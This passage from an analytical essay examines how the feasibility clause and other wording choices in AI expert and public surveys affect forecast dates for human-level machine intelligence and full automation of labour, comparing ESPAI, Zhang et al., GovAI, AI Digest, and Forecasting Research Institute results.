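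Adamczewski also points out that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so it can hardly object to merging across framings. But those two framings are certainly about the same event, whereas HLMI and FAOL are only if respondents read both as intended, which is in doubt. His suggested summary states when experts think it will be "feasible to automate all tasks or occupations". If many in the FAOL group were thinking of adoption, 2073 combines a date for the technology with a date for its use, and "feasible" is the wrong word for it.

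Others have also treated the gap as a matter of framing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the answers on "full automation" in its discussion of framing effects in expert surveys. In December 2024, Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the survey, welcomed the reanalysis in a short AI Impacts post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He credited it with "several improvements" and recommended it, but did not discuss the merger or the adoption reading. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts plans to use his code, which can produce either kind of result, for later waves. The survey's journal version, which Weinstein-Raun also co-wrote, came out ten months after the post and still gave 2047 and 2116 as separate forecasts.

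## What other wordings and later reports show

AI Impacts has kept the feasibility clause in every ESPAI questionnaire it has published. Other researchers have asked similar questions without it, but they all also changed the standard that machines had to meet, and usually surveyed different people, so the dates they got are weak evidence about the clause's effect.

### The 2019 survey of researchers

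The survey most similar to ESPAI went out in autumn 2019 and is reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). It sampled authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey, and two of its team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had worked on that survey too. The 289 new respondents who gave dates read a new definition, under which "human-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines collectively can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves.

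Jury service is still the example, but the exemption is broader. Respondents should "ignore tasks that are legally or culturally restricted to humans", which removes the whole task and not only aspects of it, so a juror's weighing of evidence no longer counts. Because the new sentence mentions law and culture, it also covers a little of what the feasibility clause did, at least for jobs that machines may not do at all. Nothing replaced the rest of that clause, and only the word "able" suggested that employers' slowness to adopt machines doesn't matter. But Zhang and colleagues also dropped the condition that machines be cheaper, and with it a phrase that could make people think about hiring decisions.

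The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecast with the same method, got 2058, and concluded that opinion had been stable. It may have been, but the two-year difference could also be the net result of larger effects that cancelled out. The lower threshold should make the date earlier, the missing clause should make it later for anyone who then allows for adoption, and researchers may have changed their minds in three years.

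Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 2016 respondents and gave them the 2016 wording, with both clauses. They could match 49 people to their earlier answers, and this group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. In 2019, the people who read the feasibility clause gave a date sixteen years later than the people who didn't, although the clause alone should make forecasts earlier. The demand for "every task" may have outweighed the clause's effect, but the 49 had already given a date four years later than the full sample in 2016, when everyone had the same wording. The group is also so small that its fourteen-year shift is not statistically significant.

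### "Feasible" against "achieved"

Zhang and colleagues made another change that bears more directly on the feasibility clause. For narrow tasks such as folding laundry, they replaced the 2016 survey's one-year test of feasibility with a question about when the task would be "achieved and made public". This wording requires someone to actually do the task, though one public demonstration is still far short of adoption.

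They reasoned that nobody can achieve a task before it is feasible, so an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a change in beliefs, while a later one might only reflect the expected wait between feasibility and achievement. The new respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 tasks that both surveys covered. The date for writing a bestselling novel was 24.7 years earlier and the one for the Putnam mathematics competition 29.3 years earlier, so any allowance for the wait was small compared with the increase in optimism.

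The recontacted group is more informative, because the same people answered before and after the wording of the narrow-task questions changed. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave longer timelines for the narrow tasks in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.041). Their HLMI forecasts under that framing did not change significantly (p = 0.86), and the HLMI wording had stayed the same. This is the pattern to expect if people give later dates for when a task will be "achieved" than for when it will be "feasible".

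Still, this evidence is weak. Only 41 people gave usable forecasts for the narrow tasks, a different test across all the tasks found no significant change, and researchers can change their views on novels and laundry without changing their views on HLMI. But it is probably the best available hint that researchers respond to this kind of wording at all.

### The American public and the pilot

Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans a similar question in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Under the definition in their report's chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, machines had to be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Respondents were to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people. The definition had no feasibility clause or cost condition.

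The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe used the 2016 survey's aggregation method and got a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years before the researchers' date.

They doubt that the definition explains the gap. They argue that the gap is too large, and that they had found a similar one in a pilot on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, using the definition from the 2016 researcher survey. But they then quote a different wording, which describes computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being" that complete tasks or make decisions as successfully as the average human can. This wording contains neither clause, sets no cost condition and does not mention every task.

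The pilot took place on 13 and 14 July 2017, a year before the main survey. Its median answers were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. The chapter gives no sample size. If respondents read the wording as quoted, the pilot compared two definitions that both lack the feasibility clause, so it isn't evidence that the clause makes no difference.

Zhang and Dafoe may still be right that the gap comes mostly from who answered. They cite a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median AI expert gave 2061 as the year by which there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the median reader of a news article gave 2039.

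### Two recent questions

In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for AIs "being better than humans at every cognitive task". The forecasts came from a survey of 421 respondents that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to the question printed in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), respondents were asked for the year with a 50% probability of HLMI "which can accomplish every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers".

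This wording is the first sentence of AI Impacts' definition with "cognitive" added and "unaided" removed. It omits the instructions to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage and to think about "feasibility, not adoption." "Can accomplish" still makes the question about capability, but respondents weren't told to leave adoption out.

Later summaries changed the question again. AI Futures Project left out the cost condition. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, described the milestone as unaided machines doing "every task", "seemingly including robotics". Epoch AI's version therefore requires a robot that can rewire a house, which was irrelevant to the question people answered.

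AI Digest's 2030 date is seventeen years earlier than ESPAI's 2047. The missing clause is a poor explanation for the gap, since leaving it out should make dates later. The AI Digest question also differs in covering only cognitive work. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of those respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly. ESPAI's 2047 comes from an average of fitted curves, so a fairer comparison is the median ESPAI respondent's answer in 2023 under the fixed-probabilities framing, which was 17 years, or 2040.

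The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date for similar work. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed its standing panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Under this definition, the AI may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

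The question is about capability, but it also requires the system to be "commercially available", so one that a lab kept to itself would not count. The system does not need to have any customers. More than half of the panel must also agree that AGI exists, which could take some time after the first sale.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. These are conditional dates, so they are not directly comparable with ESPAI's. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that AGI arrives by year $t$, given that it arrives before 2100. The overall probability is then

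$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times G(t)$$

and it reaches 50% when $G(t) = 0.625$. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the unconditional date in the late 2050s. This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.

| Survey | Standard for the machines | Cost | Instruction on adoption | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
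| Researchers, 2019, new wording | median paid worker, over 90% of tasks | no condition | none | 2060 |
| Researchers, 2019, 2016 wording | human workers, every task | cheaper than people | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | 2076 |
| US public, 2018 | median human, almost all tasks | no condition | none | 2026 |
| AI Digest, 2024–25 | human workers, every cognitive task | cheaper than people | none | 2030 |
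| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 90th-percentile professional, 90% of non-physical tasks | up to five times human labour | none, but the system must be on sale | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecast dates aren't consistently later or earlier when the definition includes the clause, nor are they consistently later for harder milestones. The institute's experts give later dates than ESPAI's researchers, even though their AGI doesn't have to do physical tasks and can cost more than a person. Who was surveyed, and in which year, seems to matter more than the clause or the difficulty of the milestone.

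### How readers handle the clause

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) describes the FAOL forecast as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The question does not require deployment, though some respondents may have had it in mind when they answered.

The RAND researchers also give HLMI the wrong definition when they discuss the gap between the two forecasts. They quote Müller and Bostrom's phrase about most human professions and a typical human, although their summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task. This error makes the gap look natural, because anyone would expect all labour to be automated later than most professions.

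This is odd, because the same report distinguishes more carefully than most between the first existence of a capability, its operational deployment, and the point when society measurably changes. FAOL, as worded, belongs to the first of these stages. RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting and that the researchers had to correct drafts that "conflated distinct concepts". This confusion may have come from the models, but people also make the same mistake.

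PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* correctly describes HLMI as a forecast of what "would be feasible", but then takes the 2116 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as evidence of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". The 2047 and 2116 dates are both for feasibility. A reader would think that researchers had forecast 69 years of slow adoption, when nobody had asked them how long adoption would take.

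*The case for AGI by 2030*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers two guesses about the later date. Respondents may not have thought very carefully, or they may have expected people to prefer human priests and artists even if AI were technically better. Respondents were supposed to disregard such preferences under the human-advantage clause, so the second guess explains the later date only if many of them overlooked the clause.

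More careful accounts, such as Grace and colleagues' latest paper and Adamczewski's reanalysis, use "automatable" or "feasible to automate". "Automated" would turn the forecast into a claim about what employers had done. Zhang, a designer of the public survey, made this slip in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, describing HLMI as AI "doing most economically relevant tasks", although the survey's definition says "able to perform".

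A longer instruction might help. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In a note above the scenarios, quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the institute told respondents to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption". It added that regulation, social norms and slow integration could all keep AI from doing tasks it is capable of. The note spells out the meaning of the feasibility clause and treats regulation as a barrier to adoption, a point AI Impacts' four words leave to the reader.

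### Whether feasibility is the right thing to ask about

AI researchers know more about what machines can do than about markets and law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists their "direct knowledge of technical progress and challenges" as one of the strengths of expert surveys. A machine learning career doesn't teach researchers how long a legislature takes to rewrite a licensing rule, so a forecast of adoption would mix their expertise with guesses about such matters.

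The AI Digest survey is a small test because it covered both kinds of question for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also close on three of the other four benchmarks. They forecast combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

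That fits the view that people who follow AI closely judge capability better than its effects, though a one-year forecast is very different from a forecast of HLMI. Customers also spent faster than these respondents expected, so asking technologists about adoption wouldn't necessarily produce dates that are too early.

The RAND researchers give another reason to ask about feasibility. Some capabilities are dangerous before they are widely used, so safety and security measures should be based on capability. For labour and education policy, by contrast, they think governments can watch economic change as it happens.

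The main objection is that most of a technology's effects on society come through diffusion, its gradual spread into ordinary use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites them and economic historians on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after adoption began. If AI followed that pattern, a government that used even a perfect forecast of HLMI to predict when jobs would disappear would still be wrong by decades.

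The RAND researchers think the comparison has limits because companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment. But a dispute about the length of the delay is a reason to ask about adoption as well as feasibility. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about adoption separately, in one of its panel's first three rounds of questions, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

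The harder problem is scoring the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" so that they could tell more objectively when a forecast had come true. Their example is a contest in the video game Angry Birds. Nobody had built a system that beat the best human players, but most of the winning entries in the machine competition came from academic labs with little computing power. Perhaps a large company could have built one but had never tried, though the organisers suspected that the task was still too hard. Without an attempt by a well-funded lab, nobody can tell whether a forecast of feasibility was right.

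The difficulty affects Zhang and colleagues' own count of achieved tasks. The 2016 respondents' forecasts implied that about four of the narrow tasks would be feasible by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two as achieved. They did not find the difference statistically significant, and some of the tasks they did not count may have been feasible but untested. They thought this possible for writing a good history essay and answering simple factual questions.

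The problem is far worse for HLMI, which has no stated test of feasibility. The RAND researchers point out that forecasting platforms need verifiable criteria for AGI, but that such criteria narrow the target and probably make the forecast dates earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's majority vote avoids some of that narrowing, but its result depends on a panel's opinion instead of a fact about machines.

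On balance, it is better to ask AI researchers about feasibility than about adoption, provided the survey includes a test for when something counts as feasible. AI Impacts could give such a test, and a separate question about adoption, to a random part of its sample and keep the old wording for everyone else.
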